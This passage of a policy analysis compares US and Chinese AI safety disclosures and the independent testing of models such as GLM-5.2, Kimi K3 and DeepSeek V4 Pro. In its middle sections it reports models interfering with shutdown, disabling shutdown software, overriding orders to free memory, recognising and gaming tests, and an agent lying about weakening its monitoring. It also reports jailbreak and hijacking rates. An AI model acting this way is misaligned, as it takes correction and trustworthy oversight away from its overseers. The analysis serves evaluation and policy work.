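The plan could also make Chinese models safer without leaving foreigners better informed. Developers could be required to maintain a framework without having to publish it, and emergency management depends mostly on reports to the government. California addressed this problem by requiring developers to publish their frameworks while allowing redactions. A Chinese rule could do the same, and it would have to cover summaries of test results as well as the frameworks.

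## Checking the documents against tests of the models

An American laboratory can test a Chinese model once the developer has published its weights, even if the developer has published nothing about its safety. Zhipu (Z.ai) released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 without any results on hacking, on safeguards or on how easily an attacker could hijack the model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, downloaded the weights and covered all three subjects in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 22 days after the release. Chinese institutes cannot test the leading American models this way because the developers have not published the weights.

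### Who can test whose models

CAISI copied GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on its own cloud servers, so Zhipu could not see the questions, filter the answers or substitute a better-behaved version. Other laboratories can download the same files and repeat the test, if they can afford the chips.

A Chinese tester has to use closed American models as a customer would, and even that is difficult. OpenAI began blocking API traffic from mainland China in July 2024, and in September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies under majority Chinese ownership, wherever they are based. Even so, the Shanghai AI Laboratory included nine closed American models in its two rounds of tests, and Concordia AI used OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol as a comparison in November 2026. But a customer gets the model with its guardrails on, so the tester learns little about its capabilities from a refusal.

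CAISI has much better access to American models than Chinese testers do. For its capability tests, it used versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the guardrails switched off. It can therefore examine the strongest models of both countries without guardrails. Chinese testers can do this only with Chinese models and with American open-weight models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, which are weaker than the closed American models.

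Western researchers complain about closed models too. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, told Hall that some companies give special access to people who study defence, but people who study attacks find it much harder to get. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the company first tried commercial American models, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

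### CAISI's evaluations

President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate the most capable Chinese models and publish the results. CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In early December 2026 the latest Chinese model on NIST's list of publications was GLM-5.3. The newest entries abbreviate the centre's name as CAISSI, so a search for "CAISI" may miss them.

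| Date | Model | A main result |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | The best American model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks |
| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | The most capable Chinese model at its release |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind the leading American models |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Level with GPT-5.2, from December 2025; in hacking, level with Opus 4.6, from February 2026 |
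| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Well below the best American models in hacking |
| September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | The open-weight model most capable of cyberattacks |

The estimate of eight months comes from a method that statisticians developed for school exams. In its report on V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. Model *i* has ability θ*ᵢ*, task *j* has difficulty δ*ⱼ*, and the model solves the task with probability σ(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*), where σ turns any number into a probability and gives 50% when ability equals difficulty. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts ability to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten.

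V4 Pro scored 800 points and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. A gap of 460 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by about 14, so if V4 Pro solves half of a set of tasks, GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of them. Overall, V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

The overall lag is an average, and results vary widely by subject. V4 Pro scored 97% on one set of mathematics problems, ahead of Opus 4.6 at 92%. On a set of difficult hacking exercises, it scored 32%, against 71% for GPT-5.5. The hacking score is more relevant to severe risks than the overall lag, although CAISI estimated V4 Pro's 32% from only some of the exercises.

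CAISI also tests safeguards. In its 2025 report, it found that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing a request to get past a model's refusals, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted in the material they were working with.

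GLM-5.2 did better in 2026. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it, and it refused most of the 30 openly malicious hacking requests. But it refused none of CAISI's ten practical exploit-writing exercises, which stated no malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, and in more detail. CAISI did not check whether those answers were correct, so the result shows GLM-5.2's willingness to help but is little evidence of whether its help would be useful.

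CAISI tested Kimi K3 with Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). One exercise was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The two institutes concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended business systems by itself if someone told it to and gave it a way in. However, the simulated network had no defenders, and the model wasn't penalized for tripping an alarm.

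### Objections to CAISI's results

A Chinese official could fairly object to the politics of these evaluations. When the first report came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that "American AI dominates". The report also counted how often models repeated inaccurate Chinese government narratives, which is a separate issue from severe risks. Since mid-2025, every evaluation of particular models on NIST's list has been of Chinese models, with American models included for comparison.

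Even so, CAISI has published results that do not support Lutnick's message. In 2025 it found that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than a comparable American one, but in 2026 it found that V4 Pro was cheaper than its closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. It also reported GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking, and called the model's safeguards mixed when it could have called them bad.

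The comparison of safeguards is more open to criticism. CAISI tested the American models with their guardrails on, as the public would use them, and the Chinese models from downloaded weights with no guardrails added. That comparison suits a business running GLM-5.2 on its own computers, but not someone using the model through Zhipu's website. CAISI acknowledges that tests of Zhipu's or DeepSeek's own services might give different results, especially on safeguards.

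Outsiders also can't check everything CAISI does. One of its software tests, PortBench, is private so that developers can't train models on its questions, but this means a Chinese laboratory has to take the score on trust.

Small differences in scores deserve little weight, because the same model's score can vary by a few percentage points between reports. CAISI's July report gives GLM-5.2 about 21% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. CAISI's joint report with UK AISI, published about two weeks later, gives it 24%. K3's 32% is still clearly higher. The wording of a prompt can affect scores even more. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Zhipu had recommended.

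### A test that DeepSeek paid for

DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to assess V4 Pro 0813, the August version of its flagship model. Concordia AI designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results. According to Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*, DeepSeek gave up any veto and agreed not to review or change the findings.

On paper, these terms are stricter than METR's for Claude Opus 5.5, but METR worked without pay, whereas a consultancy may hope for repeat business. The European AI Office chose Concordia AI as one of 20 organisations for a workshop on the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators. This suggests that Concordia AI is respected in the field, but the workshop did not certify anyone.

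Concordia AI tested the model as a black box, sending requests through an API and reading the answers without examining the model's inner workings. This is a little surprising, since the model's weights are public. The model's trained refusals stayed in place even in the tests without guardrails, but Concordia AI checked its records for refusals that might have lowered the capability scores.

It compared the model with DeepSeek's April version and with GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and GPT 5.6 Sol.

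| Risk area | What Concordia AI found |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | The model helps people find and exploit flaws, but can't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself |
| Biological risks | It beats human baselines on some tests and may help with laboratory problems and with reading DNA and protein sequences |
| Chemical risks | It knows a lot of chemistry, but was not the strongest model tested in advanced reasoning or knowledge of hazardous compounds |
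| Harmful manipulation | Its attempts are easier to spot than its predecessor's; it avoids harmful persuasion more often than before, but clearly less often than the other models |
| Loss of control | It has limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act secretly for long periods, but it sometimes interfered with shutdown |

Concordia AI judged the model less dangerous in all five areas than both the strongest open-weight model and the strongest closed one. If that ranking is right, the model would have fallen into L1, the lightest tier, in every area covered by the policy DeepSeek published a week later.

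The results on safeguards are less comforting. When testers kept adapting their jailbreaks to the model's answers, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. The model was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models with guardrails on, but broke safety rules much more often without them. Stan reports that FAR.AI, an American research group, had also called V4 Pro's built-in safeguards brittle in an earlier test.

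The model is less capable of harm than its rivals, but users can fairly easily draw out the harmful capabilities it has. Concordia AI warns that lower dangerous capabilities do not necessarily mean lower risk in use, which an official would miss by quoting only the comparison with other models.

The assessment also came too late to influence this release, though it could influence DeepSeek's next one. *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* (2026), an article on the IT news site it-daily, gives the model's release date as 13 August, about 15 weeks before the assessment. In November, Tencent took the better approach of having two safety firms, Alice and Fangcun AI, test its Hy4 model before release.

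### The shutdown result

In staged situations, V4 Pro 0813 interfered with shutdown 40% of the time without guardrails and 12% of the time with them. These results show that DeepSeek's training had not reliably taught the model to accept being switched off. They do not show that it wants to survive, and because the situations were staged, they do not estimate how often it would interfere with shutdown for an ordinary user.

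A month earlier, a second Chinese group, Fangcun AI, got a similar number from another DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash-1017. The group, whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that after a warning that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. The figure fell to 2% when the instructions explicitly told the model to allow shutdown.

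That drop is the best clue to why the model behaves this way, since a model determined to stay on would presumably not give up because of one sentence in its instructions. Fangcun AI suggests that the model's drive to finish its task can override caution. Another of its tests supports this: during a long task, the model stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite orders not to interfere with it. The behavior is still dangerous, because a user may forget the extra instruction or not know that the model needs it.

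The 40% and 39% figures are probably close by coincidence, because the two groups tested different models in different ways. It is more useful to know that both groups found the problem, particularly since DeepSeek paid for one assessment and gave the other no money, free computing or special access. Fangcun AI also found improvements over earlier V4 models, for example in scenarios involving blackmail.

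Fangcun AI ran its tests from 4 to 25 October, but DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash-1017 only on 17 October. Fangcun AI therefore had at most nine days to test the new model through the public API, which is a short time to look for rare behaviour. It presumably spent the earlier days testing older models.

### Models that recognise a test

Fangcun AI cautioned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was in a test. Concordia AI also saw this frequently in some well-known tests, including one on resistance to shutdown, which makes the 40% figure harder to interpret. Concordia AI also found that the model tended to search for answers directly or exploit weaknesses in the test environment instead of solving the problem.

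Recognising safety tests is fairly new in Chinese models. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) describes work by Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, on models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu. The researchers used a test from Anthropic that puts a model in a fictional situation where something threatens its goals or its continued operation. In a few months, the rate at which Chinese models recognised the test rose from almost nothing to near that of American models. The rate for Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus was nearly 80%. DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional.

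Clement Neo, the laboratory's founder, worries that a developer's own tests might then not reflect how a model behaves in use. The error could go in either direction. A model that suspects a test may behave well because it has learned that testers reward good behaviour, in which case the true rate of interference would be above 40%. It might also treat the scenario as a game with nothing at stake and interfere more readily than it would in a real office.

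Test recognition affects some results more than others. A high score for ability is still good evidence, because recognising a test doesn't enable a model to write a working exploit. A low score is less certain, since a model could deliberately do badly. Results about a model's inclinations, such as whether it lies or resists shutdown, are affected most. Comparing recognition rates across versions would help, because an apparent gain in safety is less convincing if the newer model also recognises tests more often.

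### Checking a claim

The benchmark results in DeepSeek's technical report on V4 put the April version of V4 Pro roughly level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. This claim is about general ability, but checking it matters for safety because a model that has caught up with the leaders needs more thorough testing than a weaker one.

A reader should first check that the claim and the test cover the same version. CAISI tested V4 Pro in April 2026 with DeepSeek's recommended settings and maximum reasoning, so the claim and the test match. The reader should then break the claim into parts that a test could confirm or refute.

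| Part of the claim | Matching evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek reported its score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, correctly | CAISI reproduced the result | Supports |
| V4 Pro is level with Opus 4.6 in science and mathematics | 90% against 91% on GPQA-Diamond; 97% against 92% on a mathematics set | Supports |
| V4 Pro is level with Opus 4.6 in general | 44% against 60% on PortBench; 32% against 46% on hacking exercises | Contradicts |
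| V4 Pro is as safe as Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek's benchmark results make no such claim, and these tests measure ability | Does not bear on it |

DeepSeek's figures were accurate as far as CAISI checked them, but they made the model as a whole look better than it was. DeepSeek may have picked benchmarks that favoured the model, or the model may have seen similar questions in training. CAISI's tests can't distinguish between these explanations. CAISI had at least committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results.

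Zhipu placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between those of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI measured it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. This kind of exaggeration is fairly harmless where severe risks are concerned, because a model that is weaker than advertised is usually less dangerous too.

Exaggerated claims about safeguards are more serious. In August 2026, the journalists Baptista and Chen reported that Zhipu said it had given GLM-5.3 several layers of protection, including training to reject malicious tasks and systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. The following month, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

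This contradicts any suggestion that the protections are hard to get around, but it doesn't show that Zhipu failed to build them. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu with an obvious interest in the result, so an official should look for a second test before quoting the percentages. The wider finding that GLM-5.3 is a capable attacker has better support. CAISI also found this, and in tests by the security firm Irregular, the model completed three of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests.

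Axios reports that Zhipu acknowledged it could not control how people use or modify GLM-5.3 once the weights were public.

### What tests of a model leave out

A test covers the model as the tester set it up. CAISI gave models a standard agent program and a limited budget for each task, and it did not try altering the Chinese models' weights to remove their refusals, as an attacker could. It therefore describes its results on safeguards as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model. Foerster argues that much of the danger comes from the software around a model, which can let the model run code or open files. A criminal group with better software and more patience than CAISI might get GLM-5.2 to do considerably more than CAISI did.

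Most tests also come too late to affect a release. Kimi K3 was a partial exception. CAISI and UK AISI published their results on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. But because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, the two agencies could run only a few hacking tests, and they had to estimate its overall hacking ability from a single benchmark. UK AISI planned to test K3 on the same basis as other open-weight models once the weights were public.

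Other claims in a safety document can't be checked by testing published weights. CAISI can't learn by testing GLM-5.2 how well Zhipu protects its computers from thieves, or what Zhipu's staff do with models before release. It also can't test MIM, the code-breaking model that MiniMax did not release, unless MiniMax agrees.

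## What Washington and Beijing can each conclude

Analysts in Washington and Beijing have to decide how much to believe foreign companies that have obvious reasons to look careful. A statement is useful evidence that a company is careful only if a careful company is more likely to make it than a careless one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of careful developers and 80% of careless ones would sign a general pledge. If an analyst initially thought a developer equally likely to be careful or careless, seeing it sign would raise the chance that it is careful from 50% to only 53%. Now suppose that 30% of careful developers but only 5% of careless ones would hold back a finished model. Seeing a developer do that would raise the chance from 50% to 86%.

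### What makes a disclosure credible to a rival

A careless company is less likely to make a statement if it loses the company money or hurts its reputation, if outsiders can check it, or if it limits what the company may do later. The table ranks five real examples from strongest evidence to weakest.

| Example | Cost to the company | Who can check it | Effect on later conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
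| 1. OpenAI admits that its models broke into Hugging Face, July 2026 | Embarrassment, and an argument for regulators to step in | Hugging Face, which investigated the break-in itself | None promised |
| 2. DeepSeek pays for a test that finds its model interfering with shutdown, November 2026 | A fee and bad publicity | Anyone who downloads the weights | None promised |
| 3. MiniMax keeps its code-breaking model MIM internal, November 2026 | Possible customers | Experts can run the published attack code, but not the model | None promised |
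| 4. DeepSeek promises not to publish L3 weights without a safety margin, December 2026 | Nothing so far | Nobody outside, while the margin stays internal | Binding on paper |
| 5. Zhipu signs the Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Almost nothing | Anyone, once the deadline had passed | Binding on paper, but no published framework by June 2026 |

OpenAI arguably had little choice but to admit the break-in, since Hugging Face knew about it too. That makes the admission less impressive as a sign of candour, but doesn't make it less reliable. MIM is harder to rank because a company that calls its model too dangerous to release is also advertising it.

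DeepSeek's promise would rank higher if the company showed that it had refused or delayed at least one release under the rule. A large American developer's framework already deserves more weight than DeepSeek's because California law requires the developer to follow it.

### An assessment of China, for Washington

In this table and the one for Beijing, "unsupported" means that public evidence does not establish the conclusion. The conclusion may still be true.

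| Conclusion | Support | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek recognises all four severe risks | Well supported | Its policy names them, and it paid for outside tests of them |
| Moonshot and MiniMax regard hacking ability as dangerous | Well supported | Each weakened or withheld a model |
| Chinese developers in general regard help with biological weapons as dangerous | Weakly supported | DeepSeek's policy covers it, but few other companies have published tests |
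| Written rules decide what DeepSeek releases | Weakly supported | The rules exist, but have no record of use |
| Written rules decide what other Chinese developers release | Unsupported | Their announcements concern single models |
| Chinese developers keep their internal models under control | Unsupported | DeepSeek's tiers cover only candidates for release |
| Chinese developers protect unreleased weights from thieves | Unsupported | Tests of published models cannot show this |
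| The Chinese state checks models for severe risks before release | Unsupported | Its compulsory tests mostly concern content |

If a Chinese company publishes no work on severe risks, the government in Beijing is unlikely to hold such work from the company either. The Asia Society, an American policy organisation, writes in its briefing *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* that many Chinese ministries and security agencies have an interest in advanced AI, but none has clear authority to evaluate its risks.

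Some Chinese writers make a similar complaint. In *AI末日论吵翻美国，中国为何静悄悄？* ("The AI doom debate has America in uproar; why is China quiet?"), an essay for the business site Huxiu, 陈玉立 (2026) argues that China has plenty of rules but that it is hard to verify what companies do in practice. By the end of 2025, 748 generative AI services had registered with the authorities. 陈 also notes that Chinese technical teams rarely tell the public what serious harm their own models could do. Washington should therefore not conclude from the lack of public argument that China leaves AI unregulated, or treat the regulation as evidence about severe risks.

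The essay quotes a Chinese analyst, 李勇 (Li Yong), who says regulators focus on present harms because Chinese models trail the best foreign ones and extreme risks are further off. This probably describes official priorities accurately, though M4 has since weakened the argument for those priorities.

### An assessment of America, for Beijing

| Conclusion | Support | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI test for severe risks | Well supported | They publish findings with their main releases, and outsiders have tested the same models |
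| An American model has reached a very dangerous level of hacking ability | Well supported | OpenAI itself placed Astra at "Critical" |
| American models can help amateurs make biological weapons | Weakly supported | Anthropic treats its models as if they can, as a precaution |
| American developers admit serious failures | Well supported | OpenAI has published 19 cases and Anthropic has disclosed four break-ins |
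| They admit all their serious failures | Unsupported | The companies choose what to publish |
| They have loosened promises to pause | Well supported | Anthropic's old and new policies are both public |
| Company frameworks limit what the American government does with the models | Unsupported | Much of the government's work is classified |
| A human will decide on every major American military action that uses AI | Weakly supported | An American official has described such an agreement, but nobody has explained how it would work |

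The American government knows things about these models that the system cards leave out. The Asia Society reports that since April 2024 the Energy Department's nuclear security agency and the national laboratories have assessed Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a Top Secret environment. In February 2026, Anthropic removed nuclear and radiological weapons from the lower threshold in its safety policy. A Chinese analyst who compared only the policy's old and new versions might think the company had stopped worrying about these weapons, but the secret tests make that unlikely.

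A June 2026 executive order added a classified test of hacking ability. It encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days' access before release, but taking part is voluntary and the threshold is secret. When an American company releases a model, Beijing can't tell whether the US government tested it or what it found. The National Security Agency, which the Asia Society expects to insist on a major role, works on both attack and defence. Public documents don't show whether the government also uses what it learns in these tests for attack.

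The Asia Society also reports that officials told CAISI in June to pause publishing its evaluations. CAISI still published reports on two Chinese models in July, so either the pause was short or it didn't apply to Chinese models.

### Are the American warnings marketing?

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the risk of AI killing everyone in the next ten years at more than 10%. Chinese writers asked whether such warnings were sincere.

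*AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* ("Real worry or another way of showing off?"; 于雷, 2026) reports a debate among editors at TechCrunch, an American technology site. Kirsten Korosec suggested that companies may be showing off, perhaps unintentionally, when they disclose that their models have broken through limits, because nobody fears losing control of a weak model. Anthropic was preparing to go public, and investors might take danger as a sign of technical leadership. Sean O'Kane replied that incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in did not look like polished publicity. Anthony Ha gave Coxon more credit than executives who talk about risk, because Coxon had lost his job over his view. Ha was less impressed by the 10% figure, which had no basis that anyone could check.

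Other Chinese articles question the evaluators' motives. 爱范儿's *Anthropic大瓜被扒出* (2026) reports a charge by the American blogger Kevin Bass that METR is not truly independent, because an early investor in Anthropic is the source of charitable money that supports the groups around it. The article also reports the objections that nobody had found a grant directly to METR from the foundations in question, and that such a grant would not prove its evaluations were a sham. METR says it worked without pay on Claude Opus 5.5, which answers part of the charge, but a Chinese reader could still reasonably ask who pays METR's staff.

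爱范儿 makes a better argument of its own, that predictions of AI doom are hard to disprove. Forecasters can say they were right if an accident happens and that their warnings worked if none does. This is a fair criticism of general statements about the end of the world, but it does not apply to a test score that another laboratory could fail to reproduce.

陈玉立 warns that disclosure can become "safety performance" (安全表演). A company that signs a pledge may still hide accidents, run tests that outsiders cannot repeat, or have a safety team with no power to stop a release. Chinese officials reading an American system card and American officials reading DeepSeek's policy should ask about all three problems.

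Chinese coverage is not all sceptical. In June, 第一财经's *“自家模型也很危险”，Anthropic CEO再次“喊话”警惕AI风险* (2026) said readers could no longer ignore what Anthropic's Mythos model could do or the risks it might pose. 新浪网's *Anthropic 万字长文* (2026) described Amodei's call for compulsory regulation as a landmark. 钛媒体's *Anthropic“狼来了”* ("Anthropic cries wolf") was more critical, pointing out that the company had filed to go public, called for a halt and released a new model within ten days.

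A warning can be sincere and still help sales, especially if it makes the company look powerful. Beijing should therefore give more weight to disclosures that make a company look incompetent, such as OpenAI's admission that an agent had lied about weakening its safety monitoring, than to an executive's estimate of the risk of extinction.

### Are the Chinese documents propaganda?

American sceptics can argue that Chinese safety documents exist to reassure foreigners, and the English wording of the July 2025 industry pledge gives them some support. *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, a Geopolitechs newsletter article, similarly says that Beijing treated the earlier AI talks partly as a way to stabilise relations, much like past climate talks, while Washington cared more about managing security risks. The China Media Project's evidence on censorship is another reason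 for doubt.

This makes it reasonable to discount general Chinese statements about safety, but it explains DeepSeek's conduct less well. DeepSeek paid an outside group to test its model and gave up any veto over the results, which a company that wanted only good publicity would be unlikely to do. Moonshot reduced a model's hacking skills, which made the product less useful to some customers. The claim that Chinese safety documents are propaganda therefore has weak support when applied to the pledges and no support when applied to these decisions.

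Chinese commentators explain away American concern. Asia Times (2026) reports that state media and commentators believed Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared China was gaining an advantage, and that they expected Washington to tighten controls on Chinese AI.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The remark supports American industrial policy, but it also has some factual basis, since CAISI's tests found that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks.

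### Terms and threats that readers mistake abroad

In September 2026 the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" with China and a channel for "SI incidents", while the Chinese State Council announced an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews, quotes both texts and explains that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. A Chinese translator who didn't know this might conclude that Washington wanted to discuss only AI far more intelligent than people, and that the agreement didn't cover incidents with current models.

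Chinese categories can mislead Americans as well. In its early safety tests, CAICT classified hazardous chemicals as illegal content, along with gambling and pornography. An American looking for a section on weapons might miss them, or might find them and think CAICT tested whether a model makes weapons easier to build, when it tested what the model would say.

American frameworks treat foreign states as possible threats. Anthropic's higher weapons threshold, for example, covers help to state programmes, a description that fits many countries. American officials have been blunter, as when Commerce Secretary Lutnick contrasted American AI with "adversary AI". A Chinese reader could easily attribute that hostility to the company documents too. But the suspicions 爱范儿 and 于雷 raise are about money, and neither complains that Anthropic casts China as an enemy.

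### A comparison of 44 documents

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for subjects on which the two countries already agreed. In April 2024 they collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, including government policies, company white papers and papers published with models. Researchers fluent in both languages read the originals line by line and sorted 430 passages by risk and by approach to governance, using categories adapted from AGORA. Two of these researchers independently rated the overlap on each subject and settled disagreements by discussion.

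| Overlap | Risks | Approaches to governance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; bringing interested parties together |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias; lack of explainability; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing and registration; watermarking; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
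| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; information disclosure; input controls; liability; pilots and testbeds |

The ratings for transparency and disclosure are consistent because they cover different things. Both countries' documents said that users should be able to understand the AI systems they deal with, but there was much less agreement on requiring developers and others to disclose information to third parties, including the public. The study discusses only strong and moderate overlaps in detail, so it does not explain the low rating for disclosure.

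The study's results need updating. Government agencies supplied 161 of the 189 American passages, many of them from an executive order by President Biden that has since been rescinded. The sample included only three American company documents, which supplied 22 passages. The study also found little concern about AI persuasion in China and much more in America, partly because OpenAI's framework covered it. By December 2026, DeepSeek's policy covered manipulation, while OpenAI's framework did not.

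Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that the two governments discuss how to test models for abilities that matter to national security and how to keep those abilities from criminals and terrorists. They would leave reliability and ordinary product safety to standards bodies. For unofficial meetings of experts, they suggest newer ideas such as model registration and thresholds based on computing power. They warn that common ground doesn't show where talks would be most valuable. Disclosure, where overlap is weak, may need discussion more than reliability does.

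### What the 2026 talks have asked of developers

The two governments first held official AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. According to the Asia Society, the talks did not continue after the American administration changed, mainly because generalist diplomats and security officials ran them without support from technical bodies. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to resume talks. *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) described the September round as the first official talks devoted exclusively to AI in Trump's second term.

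Later that month, at the White House, Xi urged safeguards and Trump resisted curbs, as The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported. They still agreed to continue the dialogue and set up the channel for incidents.

Neither announcement asks developers to publish anything. The closest either government has come is a 10 November speech in which Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports no mention of system cards or frameworks in the speech. The governments could exchange testing methods privately without either country's public learning more.

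The incident channel could have a greater effect on companies, because a government can pass on an alert only if it knows about the incident. But a week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. It is also unclear whether an escape like the one from OpenAI's test environment would be serious enough to report.

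Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in "any military decisions" made with AI, but in the same interview he limited the agreement to "major" military actions. The narrower wording could exclude a great deal of ordinary warfare. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. The agreement is also difficult to check from abroad, and company safety documents would be little help.

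### Proposals for sharing more

The Asia Society proposes regular contact between technical bodies, with political oversight and a few narrow confidence-building measures. It suggests that biological and nuclear risks may be the easiest place to start, because neither government wants biological or nuclear weapons to spread. Cybersecurity is more sensitive, because the United States accuses China of hacking its infrastructure.

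Companies could also test each other's models. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #82* that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed to do this with their public models earlier in the year. Two companies in the same city couldn't close such a deal, so OpenAI and DeepSeek are unlikely to reach one soon.

Work on a shared vocabulary is further along. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have held 14 unofficial dialogues on AI since October 2019. Each has published three reports on AI terms, according to the centre's *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (2026). If developers used a shared glossary, American readers would be less likely to misunderstand what DeepSeek means by "systemic risks".

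The announcements from the September summit include neither a shared template nor bilingual publication, though both would take little work. A template could be a single page attached to each system card or model card. The developer would use it to state which version it tested, whether the guardrails were on, whether testers had removed the trained refusals, and who outside the company had seen the results. This information wouldn't help an attacker much. A bilingual document would have to specify which language prevails, since the commitments in the Chinese and English texts of the July 2025 pledge differ slightly.
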